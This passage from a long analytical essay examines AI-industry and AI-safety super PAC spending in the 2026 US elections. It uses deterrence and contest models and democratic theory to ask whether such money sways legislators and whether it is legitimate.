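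The research also applies to the Manhattan race. The effect of advertising depends on the balance between candidates, and Bores' supporters spent far more than Leading the Future did, so the AI money as a whole probably helped him or made no difference, even though he lost. But Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher would have offset much of that advantage.

### What the networks say about their results

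Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, and its leader Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." The Democrats it backed won, but most of its Republicans lost, including Singer, on whom it had spent more than three times what Leading the Future spent on his opponent. Public First was founded to show that both parties could support stronger AI rules, but in 2026 its money did not protect Republicans who might have supported them.

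Leading the Future told Politico that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who actually cared, Gage reports. The group had money left over, so this was a reasonable thing to say, but it was also convenient after the group lost its largest general election race. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said more bluntly in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

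The Guardrails Alliance set itself a different test. Before the election, its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that the year would show whether candidates who took industry money and opposed real regulation lost, and whether people clearly understood the money as a central reason. Graham, Flint and Buckhout meet the first condition. The second depends on what politicians and reporters believe, and they can believe the money was a central reason even if it had no effect on the results.

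## Can the money deter legislators even when its candidates lose?

A super PAC can influence a law without winning an election. If a legislator drops an AI bill because she fears an $8 million campaign against her, the industry gets what it wanted for free, and counting election wins and losses would understate its influence. But this kind of influence is hard to prove, because the absence of a bill doesn't show why nobody introduced it.

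### The iceberg model

In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, the economists Chamon and Kaplan (2013) argue that much of an industry's influence comes from money it could spend but doesn't. They use this to explain why industries give politicians so little compared with what they seem to get back, a gap that leads some researchers to conclude that contributions don't buy much. For example, government auditors estimated that federal sugar policy was worth more than $1 billion to the US sugar industry in 1998, yet the industry contributed only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle.

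Chamon and Kaplan's model has two candidates and one interest group, which wants a policy that voters dislike. The group doesn't care who wins, and the candidates care only about winning. A candidate loses some votes by supporting the policy but gains some from campaign money. In earlier models, the group offered each candidate money for her support. Chamon and Kaplan let the group also threaten to give money to her opponent if she refuses.

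Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and would give her opponent $10,000 if she refused. Refusing would lose her $2,000 and put $10,000 into the campaign against her, so she will do as much for the group as she would for a $12,000 gift. The weaker candidate receives nothing but also has a reason to help. If he refuses, the group can raise its gift to his opponent from $2,000 to $10,000, so he acts as if he had $8,000 at stake. Only the $2,000 gift would appear in the public records.

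The group can make the same threat in many races at once. Seventeen sugar industry committees ended the 1998 cycle with $800,000 in reserve. Eleven of them had enough to give the legal maximum of $10,000 to the opponent of any House member who crossed them, for a total of $110,000 per race. The reserve could have covered that amount in only about seven races, but the committees could threaten to spend it in any of the 435. If the same dollars are counted in every race, the possible contributions come to $48 million, 40 times what the committees actually gave in House races.

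To test the model, Chamon and Kaplan used records of House elections from 1984 to 1990. Committees that gave to both parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that such groups will give mainly to likely winners and rely on threats in close races. Consistent with this, the average winner of a lopsided race received about $182,000 from these committees, compared with about $133,000 for the average candidate in a close one. But a close race has two serious candidates, and the committees gave more in total to each close race, about $266,000 compared with $185,000 for a lopsided one. The model can allow for this if the groups care far more about the policy than voters do.

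None of these figures records an actual threat, and Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document. Their best example of retaliation is the tobacco industry. After Democrats supported laws that hurt the industry, its committees cut the party's share of their contributions from 49% in 1990 to 21% in 1998.

The contribution limits in the sugar example don't apply to super PACs. Chamon and Kaplan concluded that the court rulings of 2010 must have increased interest groups' influence, but that large groups might spend less, because the threat of larger spending could be enough by itself. This makes the theory hard to test with spending totals, since a super PAC that spends little could be powerful or irrelevant.

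Leading the Future's preference for safe seats fits the model, but its $8 million attack on Alex Bores doesn't, because in the model a threat that works never has to be carried out. The attack makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. The model leaves out such warnings, along with primaries and rival interest groups, both of which mattered a great deal in 2026. Before the Manhattan primary, Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report, that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the winning side would use its victories as "sort of a threat towards other candidates."

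### A worked case

A legislator will drop a bill when the chance that a group attacks her over it, multiplied by the electoral harm an attack would do her, is greater than the bill's value to her.

Suppose a legislator values keeping her seat at 100 and passing her AI bill at 1. An industry group can afford two large attacks, and she is one of eight legislators sponsoring similar bills, so she puts her chance of being attacked at 25%. She thinks attacks are equally likely to be powerful, reducing a target's chance of reelection by 16 percentage points, or weak, reducing it by 2. Her expected loss is therefore 9 if the group attacks her, and 25% of that is 2.25. This is more than the bill is worth to her, so she drops it.

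Now suppose she watches the group attack other candidates in close races. She thinks that the target would lose 60% of the time if attacks are powerful and 40% of the time if they are weak. Each time a target survives, she becomes less afraid:

| Targets who have survived | Chance that attacks are powerful | Expected loss if attacked | Expected loss from sponsoring the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.0 | 2.25 |
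| 1 | 40% | 7.6 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 23% | 5.2 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 12% | 3.6 | 0.91 |

The legislator will sponsor the bill only after five others in a row have been attacked and won anyway. Visible defeats of the super PACs' candidates weaken the threat, but slowly, because one close race is little evidence of how powerful an attack is.

She could also become braver without seeing any defeats. Legislators are safer acting together than alone: if 20 sponsored such bills instead of eight, her chance of an attack would fall to 10% and her expected loss to 0.9. A rival network that promises to defend targets, as Public First did for Bores, also reduces the harm from an attack. If an attack brings in enough donations and sympathy, it could even help its target, and an ambitious legislator might hope to be attacked.

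The threat works best on legislators who care only a little about the bill. A legislator who values it at 5 will go ahead in every row of the table. The sponsors who make news by defying a super PAC are probably the hardest to deter, so we can't infer from their defiance how many less committed colleagues quietly moved on to another subject.

### Which defeats should reassure legislators?

Leading the Future's best-known losses in November were by candidates it supported, such as Darline Graham. They make the network's help look less valuable, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill needs to know what happens to candidates the network attacks. It spent money against only one, Bores, and he lost.

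The crypto industry has attacked more people. This table combines figures from White with those for 2024 and for Bores, and some of the totals include money spent supporting the target's opponent:

| Target | Network | Spending | Result for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katie Porter, 2024 | Fairshake | About $10 million | Lost |
| Sherrod Brown, 2024 | Fairshake | About $40 million | Lost |
| Alex Bores, 2026 | Leading the Future | About $8 million | Lost |
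| Dan Osborn, 2026 | Fairshake | $13.5 million | Lost |
| Juliana Stratton, 2026 | Crypto super PACs | $10.3 million | Won |
| La Shawn Ford, 2026 | Crypto super PACs | $2.5 million | Won |
| Oliver Gilbert, 2026 | Crypto super PACs | $2.1 million | Won |
| Sherrod Brown, 2026 | Crypto industry | $64 million | Won |

Brown's comeback is the most famous of these results, but Stratton, Ford and Gilbert are better evidence that a target can survive. A Democrat could survive even a powerful attack in a year as good for Democrats as 2026. The industry spent against the other three in Democratic primaries, where the national swing between the parties couldn't help them.

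White argues that much of the super PACs' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that this dominance is now "significantly diminished." The second claim fits the crypto results but is less clear for AI, where the one target, Bores, lost. Micah Lasher, who beat him, had co-sponsored the same bill, and no AI network spent heavily against Lasher. A cautious legislator might conclude that she can safely vote for an AI bill or co-sponsor it, as long as she isn't the person most closely associated with it. If so, AI bills would have many supporters but few legislators willing to lead them.

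### Crypto votes after 2024

If Brown's defeat frightened Democrats, their support for crypto bills should have risen afterward. The closest comparison is between two House votes on how regulators should divide responsibility for crypto markets, FIT21 in May 2024 and the CLARITY Act in July 2025. Democrats voted 71 to 133 on FIT21 and 78 to 134 on the CLARITY Act. Support among the Democrats who voted rose only slightly, from about 35% to 37%.

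This comparison could understate or overstate the money's effect. By May 2024, Fairshake had announced its $78 million fund and Porter had lost, so some Democrats may already have been afraid before the first vote. The two bills also differed. The House's membership had changed too, so some of the seven extra votes could have come from new members rather than from members who changed their minds.

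The GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar), did better. In July 2025, House Democrats split 102 to 110 on the bill, with the majority opposed, and President Trump signed it the next day. In the Senate, 18 Democrats supported it, including Ruben Gallego of Arizona. Fairshake's Democratic arm had spent about $10 million to help his 2024 campaign. But Gallego had helped block the bill in May, before Democrats won changes to it. His final vote could reflect gratitude, fear or agreement with the revised text.

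Brown's defeat may have mattered more by changing who ran the Senate Banking Committee than by changing how anyone voted. After he lost and Republicans took the Senate, the committee had a chairman who wanted crypto legislation. That would be influence by replacing a legislator, which, unlike deterrence, requires winning elections.

Comparing votes with Fairshake's spending wouldn't by itself show whether the money deters legislators. Chamon and Kaplan note that many studies of congressional votes find no significant effect of contributions. If every member faces the same threat, members who received money and members who didn't may all move toward the industry's position, and a comparison of the two groups would miss the effect.

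### Did anyone back down on AI?

The RAISE Act is the best candidate for an AI bill weakened by fear. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December 2025, a month after Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. We would expect this order of events if the threat worked.

However, other explanations fit at least as well. Hochul's changes brought the law closer to California's SB 53, which companies were already preparing to follow. President Trump had just signed his executive order against state AI laws. The network had threatened Bores rather than Hochul, and he kept his name on the bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before any AI super PAC existed, so a governor can side with the industry without pressure from one.

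Companies also used ordinary lobbying, which is easy to confuse with deterrence because a lobbyist can mention a super PAC without making a threat. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to figures from the reform group Issue One reported by Michigan Public. That is more than Leading the Future spent on candidates in the whole 2026 cycle.

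Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, is the clearest example of someone who didn't back down. The White House pressed him in early 2026 to drop a bill requiring transparency from AI companies. He responded by campaigning against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and in June he won his primary for the state Senate. He told Axios he would keep working on the same issues there.

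Fiefia's win shows that a Republican can defy both the industry and a Republican White House on AI and still win a Republican primary. It is weaker evidence about super PACs, because the pressure Axios described came from the administration. Utah's voters also did not punish every politician friendly to the industry. Representative Blake Moore, who had declined to directly oppose a huge data center project, won his congressional primary the same day against an opponent who had tried to make an issue of his position.

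Bores also kept campaigning on AI after the network targeted him. His campaign cited the industry's money when it asked for donations, and he later said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny. He has an obvious reason to present his defeat that way, but he did raise donations. Still, few state legislators could expect $13 million or more from a friendly network, and a little-known one might be attacked without getting any such help.

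There is little sign that legislators in general have backed away from regulating AI. More than 200 state legislators from both parties signed the June 2026 letter against suspending state AI laws, while Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars to spend. Signing a letter alongside 200 others is much safer than leading a bill. But in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Matt Sledge said he had also noticed general-election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation. Candidates who feared the industry's money more than they feared voters would have avoided the subject.

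### What the funders said, and what they plan

Sam Altman told Politico in an October interview that AI money in politics was clearly not working (translated into Russian as InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания*, 2026). According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he said that pouring money into politics wouldn't make the public feel better about AI and that many people in the industry weren't listening. He also said that he no longer gives to political candidates.

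Altman was therefore judging the money by its effect on public opinion. It could still frighten legislators even if it didn't improve public opinion. Altman also had a reason to distance himself from the money, because Greg Brockman's donation had angered some of OpenAI's staff.

Brockman's doubts may matter more for the threat, because he helped pay for it. In May, he said he didn't agree with all of the network's spending decisions, according to Stan. The next month, he told staff that he had no plans to give again. Andreessen and Horowitz have not announced a similar change.

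Leading the Future is already looking ahead to 2028. Stan reported that it finished the 2026 cycle with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. That isn't much to spread across Congress and 50 state legislatures, although attacks on state legislators can cost far less. The threat to legislators who sponsor future bills depends mostly on whether they expect the donors to refill the fund.

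Future opponents could also take Brad Carson's boast about Public First's "might" as a warning, so legislators may come to fear supporting weak AI rules as well as strong ones.

### How could we tell fear from agreement or gridlock?

Congress has passed little of anything, so its failure to pass an AI law isn't evidence of deterrence. In June, Michigan Public reported that AI legislation was stalled "along with nearly everything else," and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A better test would be whether AI bills fail more often than bills with similar support on subjects that no super PAC focuses on. If they do, deterrence would be more plausible.

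It is harder to rule out that legislators simply agree with the industry. Several of the Texas candidates Leading the Future supported already wanted light regulation, so their votes in Congress won't show whether anyone frightened them. The network also may not need to change any legislator's mind. Sledge suggests that it may just want a few friends in safe seats, since a few members who can stop a bill may be as useful as members who can pass one.

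Comparing retiring legislators with their colleagues is one way to test whether the money deters legislators. Retiring members have no election to lose, so the threat of spending against them shouldn't move them. If they are noticeably more willing to sponsor strict AI bills than colleagues who share their party and past views on AI, fear is a likely reason for the difference. The comparison isn't perfect, since a retiring member may also be looking for a job in the industry or may not want to start a long fight over a bill.

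The next two years will provide another test. If fear of the spending was holding legislators back and the November results reduced that fear, more of them should be willing to lead AI bills in 2027. The new Democratic majorities in Congress will probably produce more AI bills anyway, so an increase would be more informative among Republicans and in states where the same party kept control.

Direct evidence would be more convincing than any of these comparisons, but interviews after the fact are hard to trust. A legislator who backed down has a motive to say she found flaws in the bill, and one who held firm has a motive to exaggerate the danger she faced. Emails between a sponsor and her staff from the week she dropped a bill would be much stronger evidence.

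## Does the industry's spending weaken the objection to safety advocates?

When critics say that safety advocates have too much influence, the advocates can now point to Leading the Future. They may mean that the critics are selective, that two opposing minorities balance each other, or that only one of those minorities wants what most people want. Each claim, if true, would weaken a different part of the intensity objection. Its premises are that (1) most citizens have weak views on AI risk or rank it low, (2) a small group has influence beyond its numbers, and (3) influence should depend on equal votes, not intensity or resources.

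### The consistency argument

1. If influence beyond a group's numbers lacks democratic warrant, it lacks warrant whoever has it.
2. A few AI investors, executives and companies have influence beyond their numbers.
3. So anyone who faults safety advocates for such influence must fault the industry too.

The second step doesn't depend on whether the super PACs won elections, since the industry also lobbies Congress heavily. The conclusion is awkward for prominent critics such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. Both complained about the money behind AI safety, but each backs a political effort using a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

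A selective critic can still be right about the people he criticizes, though. If both the industry and safety advocates have more influence than they should, the argument shows that Andreessen and Sacks left out the industry, but it doesn't justify the advocates' influence. It also doesn't apply to critics such as Cremer and Kemp, who had already extended their complaint to elites contributing to the risk.

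The industry's allies asked Congress for a new law, the moratorium on state rules. A critic might argue that the cases differ because the industry is only defending itself against new laws, but this request weakens that argument.

The argument has more force if we apply premise 3 to everyone else in politics. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, Walker (1983) surveyed national associations that took an interest in federal policy. Of the 564 that replied, almost 80% had organized around an occupation or industry. His examples include the National Soybean Producers Association and the Motorcycle Industry Council. Motorcycle manufacturers are a tiny minority who care far more about motorcycle rules than the rest of us do. If influence should depend only on equal votes, their lobbying is unjustified too.

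Few critics of safety advocates would accept that. Those who don't will have to narrow premise 3, most obviously by keeping the part about resources and dropping the part about intensity. They could then accept motorcycle makers who write to Congress and still object to a donor who buys $8 million of advertising. Critics who are willing to condemn the soybean growers too can keep all of premise 3.

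### The balance argument

1. One intense minority is already pulling AI policy its way.
2. A second intense minority, pulling the other way, offsets the first.
3. When the two offset each other, policy ends up about where equal votes would have put it.
4. So the second minority makes the outcome fairer.

This challenges premise 2, because a group loses its extra influence if someone else offsets it. Both camps have used this argument to justify their own spending.

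The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar argument about business in *American Capitalism* (1952). He argued that giant firms had replaced small ones in much of the economy, so competition no longer restrained them as the textbooks said it should. According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, he thought large unions had grown up to offset the firms' power, and that these competing centers of power protected consumers. In a later introduction to the book, he still regarded this "countervailing power" as the best answer to economic power, and cited chain stores as the check on big food companies.

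The comparison with AI politics is loose. A union bargains with the firm that employs its members, so the people with a grievance take part in the negotiations. The AI networks both spend money on third parties instead of bargaining with each other, and the workers who fear for their jobs control neither network. Galbraith also conceded that countervailing power fails during inflation, when a firm can grant a raise and pass the cost on to its customers. The two AI camps could also settle at someone else's expense, for example by agreeing on audits that large developers can afford and start-ups can't.

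Pluralist political scientists held a comparable view of government. In David Truman's account, groups keep organizing against one another until they reach a new equilibrium. Nelson Polsby added that researchers shouldn't assume citizens have grievances they haven't expressed. If the pluralists are right, it isn't a problem that call center workers have no super PAC.

### Who is missing from the balance?

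E. E. Schattschneider, another political scientist, criticized the pluralists in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He called the range of organized groups "amazingly narrow" and wrote that "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent" (quoted in MDWiki's *Elmer Eric Schattschneider*). Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady later took the title of *The Unheavenly Chorus* from that line. According to Boston College, their evidence on individuals and organized interests showed persistent class differences in who gets heard.

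The AI networks fit his description. Their main known donors disagree about AI policy, but any balance between them is largely among wealthy people in technology.

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, raised a further objection that would hold even if the two sides were perfectly matched. He rejected the picture of politics as a tug of war. He argued that a society has far more potential conflicts than it can fight about, and that a conflict becomes important only by displacing others. Deciding what the fight is about therefore gives more power than winning it. He called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

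The two AI networks mostly disagree about what frontier developers must do and which level of government should make them do it. A person who worries mainly about her electricity bill or her job has no side to join in that dispute. But the networks don't fully control which issues reach voters. In November 2026, opponents of data centers put their own question on local ballots in ten states, and neither network had asked for it.

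In *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966), Walker answered Polsby that people may stay out of politics because they are satisfied, but also because they feel inadequate, have no group to support them, or face opposition when they try to take part. His main example was Black Americans, whom violent repression had long kept out of ordinary politics, and whose silence nobody could reasonably read as contentment. His 1983 survey found that groups depended even more on money from outside their membership than on attracting members, which suggests that people may also be silent because no patron wanted to pay for a group.

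This also weakens premise 1 a little. Critics infer from AI's low rank in polls that most people don't much care about it, but a person may rank an issue low because no politician has ever offered her a way to act on it.

Walker's alternative to the pluralist view somewhat helps the safety advocates' case. He thought politicians learn to avoid subjects that would unite powerful people against them. Social movements from outside the system can force such subjects onto what he called "the agenda of controversy". Safety advocates can fairly say they did this for AI risk. But Walker was describing movements that arose from the general public, whereas AI safety spent its first decade mainly persuading elites. He also counted the Ku Klux Klan among his examples, so getting a subject onto the agenda doesn't by itself give a movement democratic legitimacy.

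Robert Dahl (1966) replied to Walker in the same issue of the journal, in *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"*. He protested that he and the others had been trying to describe how politics works, and that Walker had mistaken this for a defense of it. If Walker meant that very unequal participation is undesirable in a democracy, Dahl wrote, "I heartily concur." So even the best-known pluralist offers no support for the claim that competition among organized groups produces the same results as equal votes would.

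### Tullock's contest

The economist Gordon Tullock developed a simple model of two sides spending money to win the same prize. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the work that followed, applies it to elections and lobbying.

Each side has a stake, meaning what winning is worth to it, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. If side A spends 3 and side B spends 1, A has a 75% chance. Side A's expected gain is therefore

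A/(A + B) × V<sub>A</sub> − A,

where A and B are the amounts spent and V<sub>A</sub> is A's stake. Each side keeps spending until one more dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of extra chance. For A, that point comes when V<sub>A</sub> × B/(A + B)² = 1, and for B when V<sub>B</sub> × A/(A + B)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives A/B = V<sub>A</sub>/V<sub>B</sub>. The two sides spend in proportion to their stakes, so each side's chance of winning is its share of the total stakes.

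If side A has 90 at stake and side B has 10, A spends 8.1, B spends 0.9, and A wins 90% of the time. If both have 50 at stake, each spends 12.5 and wins half the time.

The model gives the balance argument some support. A side with no opponent could win everything with a token sum, and even a weak opponent with 10 at stake reduces that side's chance of winning to 90%. But the formula doesn't include the number of people on each side. With the same stake and spending, Side B would have the same chance whether it was two investors or 200 million citizens. Opposition therefore moves policy toward the balance of stakes, which matches the balance of votes only by coincidence.

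The evenly matched sides also spend more in total, 25 compared with 9 for the mismatched sides. Two sides with 50 at stake could each expect 25 from a coin toss, but each can expect only 12.5 from the contest after paying for it. Corchón notes that equal rivals would all gain from a ban on the contest. The side with 90 at stake would object to a ban, because it expects 72.9 from the contest and only 45 from a coin toss.

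Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, also count the loss when the side that cares less wins. In the 90-to-10 contest, this happens one time in ten and wastes 80, for an average loss of 8. That brings the total loss to 17, still below 25. Their measure assumes that the side with the higher stake should win, which contradicts premise 3.

These costs depend on how strictly money decides the outcome. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, studied contests in which the biggest spender always wins. Two sides that each valued the prize at 50 would spend a combined 50 on average, the prize's entire value. Money decides elections less strictly. Alex Bores' supporters, for example, spent the most on AI's largest race and lost. Some of the money might also do good by informing voters, but most of the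 networks' ads didn't mention AI.

### When one side starts ahead

The contests discussed so far give each side an even chance if neither spends anything. Corchón also covers contests in which one side starts ahead. These are more useful for judging the balance argument because public support could give one side that lead. In the table, side A opposes stricter AI rules and side B supports them. The last row applies the same algebra to unequal stakes.

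| Stakes of A and B | B's chance if neither spends | Spending by A and B | B's chance after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 50% | 8.1 and 0.9 | 10% |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 12.5 and 12.5 | 50% |
| 50 and 50 | 70% | 10.5 and 10.5 | 70% |
| 90 and 10 | 70% | 14.7 and 1.6 | 21% |

When the stakes are equal, the two sides' spending cancels out and B's chance stays at 70%. If that 70% came from what voters want, the balance argument works, although the two sides have wasted 21 without changing the odds. When A has nine times as much at stake as B, B's chance falls to 21% despite its popularity.

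Nobody knows which row is closest to AI policy. We also can't tell whether the networks balance by comparing their budgets. If the two camps behaved like Tullock's contestants, we could infer their stakes from their spending, and the safeguards camp would have about 61% of the stakes by Gage's totals. But Leading the Future left money unspent, and those totals leave out what the industry spent on lobbying.

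The model also doesn't predict that an imbalance will correct itself. Nti (1999) found in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* that both sides spend more when the weaker side's stake grows, but the weaker side spends less when the stronger side's stake grows. If A's stake rises from 90 to 190 in the even-start contest, B cuts its spending from 0.9 to less than 0.5. Galbraith and Truman expected growing power to provoke opposition, but in this model it discourages it. Real donors don't always behave this way. Michael Cohen, for example, gave to Public First's super PACs partly because Leading the Future existed.

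The model also helps explain why only a narrow set of groups takes part. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) restates the rule for contests with more than two sides, in which any group whose stake is too low spends nothing. A third group joins only if its stake exceeds what the first two are already spending, which is 9 when their stakes are 90 and 10, and 25 when they have 50 each. If others have already spent 25, a group's first dollar buys about a 4% chance of winning, which is worth the dollar only if the group has more than 25 at stake. So two evenly matched networks can keep out a group that would have joined a more lopsided contest.

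### A more favorable model

*The Invisible Hand of Politics* (McMurray, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, although it models politics as the tug of war that Schattschneider rejected. Each citizen pulls policy toward what she wants, and she pulls harder the further policy is from her ideal. Each additional bit of pulling is more difficult than the last. If pulling is equally difficult for everyone, policy settles at the average of what all citizens want, which in the model also gives them the greatest total benefit.

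Suppose nine in ten citizens of a large population want AI rules with a strictness of 8 out of 10, and the rest want 2. Policy settles very near 7.4. A majority vote would choose 8, so even this ideal balance gives some weight to intensity. Now suppose each citizen who wants 2 can exert nine times as much pressure for the same cost. Policy then settles near 5, halfway between the two groups, even though one is nine times as large as the other. This is a good argument for the half of premise 3 about resources.

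McMurray agrees with Tullock that opposing efforts go to waste. If influencing policy becomes easier for everyone, people try harder, policy stays where it was, and more effort is wasted. The economist Gary Becker had also concluded that competition among interest groups gives efficient results, but Hillman points out that Becker left out what the groups spend on competing.

The balance between opposing groups is also more likely to reflect their sizes when people give time than when they give money. Corchón describes contests in which every member of both groups values a law equally. If effort gets harder the more of it a person makes, as it does for a volunteer giving up her evenings, the larger group makes more effort in total, contrary to what Mancur Olson expected. In one standard version, a group four times as large makes twice the effort, with each member doing half as much. If each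 unit of effort is as easy to give as the last, as with dollars, group size makes no difference to the total.

The super PACs balance each other with money, which probably reduces the net influence of both camps and so weakens premise 2. But we have no good reason to think that the remaining influence matches the votes.

### The majority-agreement argument

1. Most citizens want stronger AI rules, even though few of them vote on the issue.
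2. Safety advocates press for stronger rules, and the industry's networks oppose many of them.
3. A group that presses for what the majority wants adds to the majority's influence.
4. So safety advocates have a democratic warrant that the industry lacks.

Seth Hill's model shows how this could work. In the earlier example, voters 1 and 2 mildly preferred one policy, voter 3 valued the opposite policy at 3, and both candidates sided with voter 3. Let voter 3 be an AI investor, and suppose voter 1 becomes a safety advocate who also values her policy at 3. A candidate who backs the investor now has a 35% chance of winning voter 1's support, 45% for voter 2 and 65% for voter 3, or 1.45 expected votes in total. An opponent who backs the majority's policy can expect 1.55, so both candidates switch to that policy, and voter 2 gets what she wanted without having done anything.

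The advocate in this example is an intense member of the majority, and her influence isn't out of proportion to the number of people who share her aim. This argument challenges premise 2 more strongly than the balance argument does, because it doesn't require the two sides to have equal stakes. It also gives safety advocates an answer the industry can't easily copy, since only a small share of Americans think the government has regulated AI too much.

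But "stronger rules" covers many policies. Suppose the law now has a strictness of 2 out of 10, most people want 5 and safety advocates want 9. Advocates who move the law from 2 to 5 are helping the majority. If they then move it to 8, the law is as far from what most people want as it was at the start. A poll asking whether the government had done too little would get the same result whether the advocates were aiming for 5 or 9.

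Anthropic relied on general support of this kind when it announced its first donation to Public First Action. It cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and added, "We agree." It then listed what the group would support, including export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Those may be good policies, but a respondent who wanted the government to do more might have been thinking of her child's chatbot and may have no view on chip exports.

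The industry can also appeal to a majority. If lighter rules made AI cheaper or brought new medicines sooner, millions of people who will never organize to ask for these things would benefit. Anthropic grants that AI will bring enormous benefits to science, medicine and economic growth. A patient whom a delayed drug would have cured doesn't know that she has lost anything, so we can learn no more from her silence than from the silences Walker described.

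This reply is about people's interests, while the majority-agreement argument is about their opinions. Under Premise 3, influence should follow votes, so the industry can't count people who may benefit from its policies but don't currently support them. If we count interests instead, the industry's case improves, but so does the safety advocates', because everyone has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe. The two camps would then disagree about how dangerous and how useful AI is, which counting supporters can't settle.

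Safety advocates also have this justification only while the majority agrees with them. Many would press for the same rules even if most people opposed them, because they think the danger is real. If public opinion turned, they would again be a minority trying to prevail over a majority, and would need a different defense.

### A narrower objection

The original objection doesn't survive these arguments intact, but a critic can rebuild it from the parts that do:

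1. Most citizens want more regulation of AI but have no settled view on its terms.
2. A small group of donors and the specialists they fund has much more say over those terms than other citizens do.
3. Influence over the terms of a law shouldn't depend on money that most people don't have.
4. So the part of the group's say that comes from money lacks democratic warrant.

This version of the objection applies to the donors behind Public First and, by the consistency argument, to those behind Leading the Future. It has little force against a researcher whom a committee invites to testify for her expertise. It no longer includes the charge that safety advocates are defying the public on whether to regulate AI, and it is not a criticism of anyone for caring a great deal.

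The terms of a law can matter as much as its general direction. Few voters have an opinion on whether a developer should have 72 hours or two weeks to report a safety incident, or on how large a company must be before the duty applies. Legislators still have to choose those numbers, and they will mostly hear about them from people paid by one camp or the other.

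## Does the industry's spending strengthen the objection instead?

On the night he won the Manhattan primary, Micah Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in his seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment, Rogelberg reported. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so he agreed with one side about policy, but he still treated both as companies trying to buy a seat in Congress.

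Safety advocates can't assume that the industry's money makes their own look better. A critic can argue that two sets of donors crowd out the public more than one does, that safety advocates have adopted the industry's methods, and that an AI company is among the largest donors on their side.

### Escalation

1. When one network spends, the other spends to answer it.
2. Voters have limited attention for politics, so each new ad takes attention away from something else.
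3. Candidates listen more to whoever can afford the ads.
4. So two networks leave the public with less of a hearing than one would.

The claim about attention comes from philosophers who favor limits on political money. Bennett (2020), in *An Epistemic Argument for an Egalitarian Public Sphere*, imagines campaign spending rising from $1 billion to $2 billion. Voters wouldn't spend twice as long thinking about the election, so the extra billion would mostly raise the price of reaching them.

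Suppose a television station has 100 advertising slots to sell before a primary, and the price settles where the bidders' combined budgets buy exactly 100 slots. A tenants' group has $10,000 and each AI network has $30,000.

| | Price per slot | Tenants' group | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | $400 | 25 slots | 75 slots | None |
| Two networks | $700 | 14 slots | 43 slots | 43 slots |

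The second network cuts the first's share from 75 slots to 43, but it also cuts the tenants' share from 25 to 14. An opposing network can make the contest between donors fairer while making things worse for everyone else.

The AI networks can't have done this on a national scale. Spending on political advertising for the 2026 elections had passed $11 billion by late October, according to Koltai, and the $79 million from AI super PACs is about 0.7% of that. Any crowding out must have happened in a few races where the money was concentrated, especially in Manhattan.

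Lasher's experience partly supports the claim that candidates listen to funders. Fortune (2026) reported that during the campaign he suggested Bores would be beholden to the technology faction supporting him. On election night he was still talking about the companies. But he rejected both sides and won. He was able to do so because no AI network had spent heavily against him and Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. A candidate without a billionaire's help might find it harder to turn down both sides.

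Defenders of the spending reply that the fight made AI more visible to voters. In his concession statement, Bores said the industry's donors had "learned just how ready people are to push back," according to WYSU. The reply is most convincing in Manhattan, where some of the ads were about AI laws. Most of the networks' ads elsewhere didn't mention AI, so voters can't have learned much about it from them.

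Voters did notice the money. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported an October poll in which AI money hurt a candidate's image more than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. But voters can know who paid for an ad without having heard the case for or against a law.

People also learned about AI in other ways. In the In These Times article *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, two organizers from Make the Road Action, a group that canvassed hundreds of thousands of homes, say voters of both parties brought up electricity bills, lost jobs and the use of surveillance technology in immigration enforcement. The organizers credit a popular uprising against tech money, but voters can notice a higher electricity bill without a super PAC. The organizers' demands include a jobs guarantee and a tax on AI companies, neither of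 which was among the priorities Anthropic listed when it first gave to Public First Action. If candidates spend the next two years responding to the two networks, they may have less time for demands like these.

### Shared means

Safety advocates have usually asked for a hearing because of the strength of their arguments or the depth of their conviction. The industry's critics have a harder time making that claim for advocates who use the same methods as the industry:

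1. A good argument or a personal sacrifice can justify a small group's influence.
2. Ads about other subjects, paid for by hidden donors, offer voters neither.
3. Parts of the safeguards camp use such ads and such donors.
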